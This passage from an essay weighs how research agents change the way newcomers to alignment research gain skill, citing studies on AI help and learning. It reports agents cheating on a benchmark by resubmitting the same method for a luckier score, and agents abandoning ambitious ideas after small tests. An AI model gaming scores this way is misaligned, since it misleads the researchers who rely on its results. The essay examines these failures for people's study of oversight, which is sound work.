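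A second run of the tabular project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Still, the test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the researchers who designed the test are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour inside the company. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But "people still set our research priorities", and they judge which ideas and results to pursue. In more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, people had to intervene at least once. These are OpenAI's own measurements. The company hopes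 to have a more independent AI researcher by March 2028, so the division may change before a newcomer who starts now finishes her training.

### The case that set problems are losing their value

If agents can do scoped projects, a newcomer who spends months learning to do them may be training for work that few people will need. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that technical execution is no longer the main bottleneck in alignment research, and that it is harder to turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide which directions matter. Africa expects this to remain true for at least 18 months, and wants the field to stop funding people for their ability to implement ideas. He later reviewed the personas paper for Kirgis and colleagues, so his view and their result aren't entirely independent.

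According to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, organisations expect to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. This would particularly affect the people Shah calls research helpers, who carry out projects that others lead.

But this argument is about how much execution skill is worth. Solving a set problem could still teach the graduate to choose problems, even if nobody ever pays her to solve one. Automation mainly weakens the fallback defence of set problems, that she will at least learn to do something useful, so her time on entry 2.18 now has to improve her judgement to be worthwhile.

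Automation may also make some practice at coming up with ideas less valuable. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs of their agents a researcher's idea as a starting point and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The agents could drop the researcher's idea if something else worked better, and both groups read the same literature, so the ideas may have had little chance to help. But if the result holds up, agents can also think of new methods for a fixed goal, so a newcomer would do better to practise choosing the goal.

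### Whether people can judge work they haven't done

The opposing argument is that somebody has to check the agents' work, and people learn to check research by doing research. Osmani (2026) makes a version of this argument about software engineering in the post *Earning taste and judgment*. He says his taste came from thousands of repetitions of routine coding, which agents now do, so junior engineers have to acquire taste on purpose. According to the Effective Altruism Forum page, experienced engineers notice when an agent has designed code badly, while junior engineers often accept the bad design.

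Some mistakes are easy to miss without hands-on experience. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by luck. Someone who has trained a model several times with different random seeds knows how much scores can vary, and would be suspicious of a small improvement that someone who has only read agents' reports might take for progress. A newcomer wouldn't have to catch the cheating alone, though, because in this case another AI system flagged it.

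*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research is hard to supervise, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. If so, even a researcher who has done many projects by hand could be confident in a wrong result.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that gives some idea of what people lose when AI does the work for them. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

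The 26 programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the 26 without it, according to Anthropic's summary. Those with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, probably because the programmers who worked alone got more practice at debugging. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had help. With groups this small, the true effect on quiz scores could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, but it is unlikely to be zero.

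Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the people with the assistant into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
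| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people who had no assistant. The other 12 averaged about 33%. This suggests the graduate could let an agent write much of her code and still learn from it, as long as she works out why the code does what it does. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions might have learned the most anyway.

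Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI help is harmful overall. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but did worse and were more likely to give up once they lost it. A researcher who gives up too easily will have trouble learning when to drop a problem, because she will drop so many for the wrong reason.

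Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite for knowledge. Undergraduates who could use AI while studying an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay on it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without AI, and they still had this advantage a week later. The quality of their essays, which were meant to measure higher-order skills, changed little. The results may differ because Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as they could, while the undergraduates had set out to learn.

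None of these experiments measured how well people choose problems, and Shen and Tamkin's lasted about an hour. Their result is most relevant to catching an agent's errors, since much of that work is finding out why code fails. It supports doing some scoped work by hand, or at least working through an agent's code line by line, but it gives no reason to spend years on scoped work.

### Trying more ideas with an agent

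Agents could also help newcomers practise choosing problems. If an agent can test an idea overnight, a newcomer can try several of her own ideas in the two weeks that one sprint used to take. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, though they also had more computing power. An agent like those Chen and colleagues used costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus computing for training, which is a lot for a student but not for a fellowship programme.

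A newcomer would learn from these tests only if she could trust them, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected ideas far too easily. Suppose she has 20 ideas, ten of which would work if tested properly, and the agent's quick tests identify only four of those ten. The agent will report 16 failures, six of which are good ideas. Those six may well be her most ambitious, because the agents in the study began with their most ambitious hypotheses, dismissed them after small experiments and settled for weaker ones. With this feedback, she could learn to avoid ambitious problems, and each new batch of results would seem to confirm that she was right.

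She can guard against this by carefully retesting some of the failures. If she picks four of the 16 at random, she has about an 88% chance of including at least one good idea, and she will then know not to accept the agent's verdicts without checking them. But she needs some execution skill to test ideas more carefully than the agent did. So people who want newcomers to choose their own problems early have a reason to want them to learn execution too.

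A newcomer won't learn which problems matter by running experiments faster. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures themselves, because researchers had studied them widely and a deployed model could plausibly exhibit them. The agents' scores measured progress on those failures, not whether they were the right ones to work on. Chen and colleagues also point out that agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, even though it could become dangerous in more capable models. Someone still has to notice such a failure and decide it deserves a benchmark.
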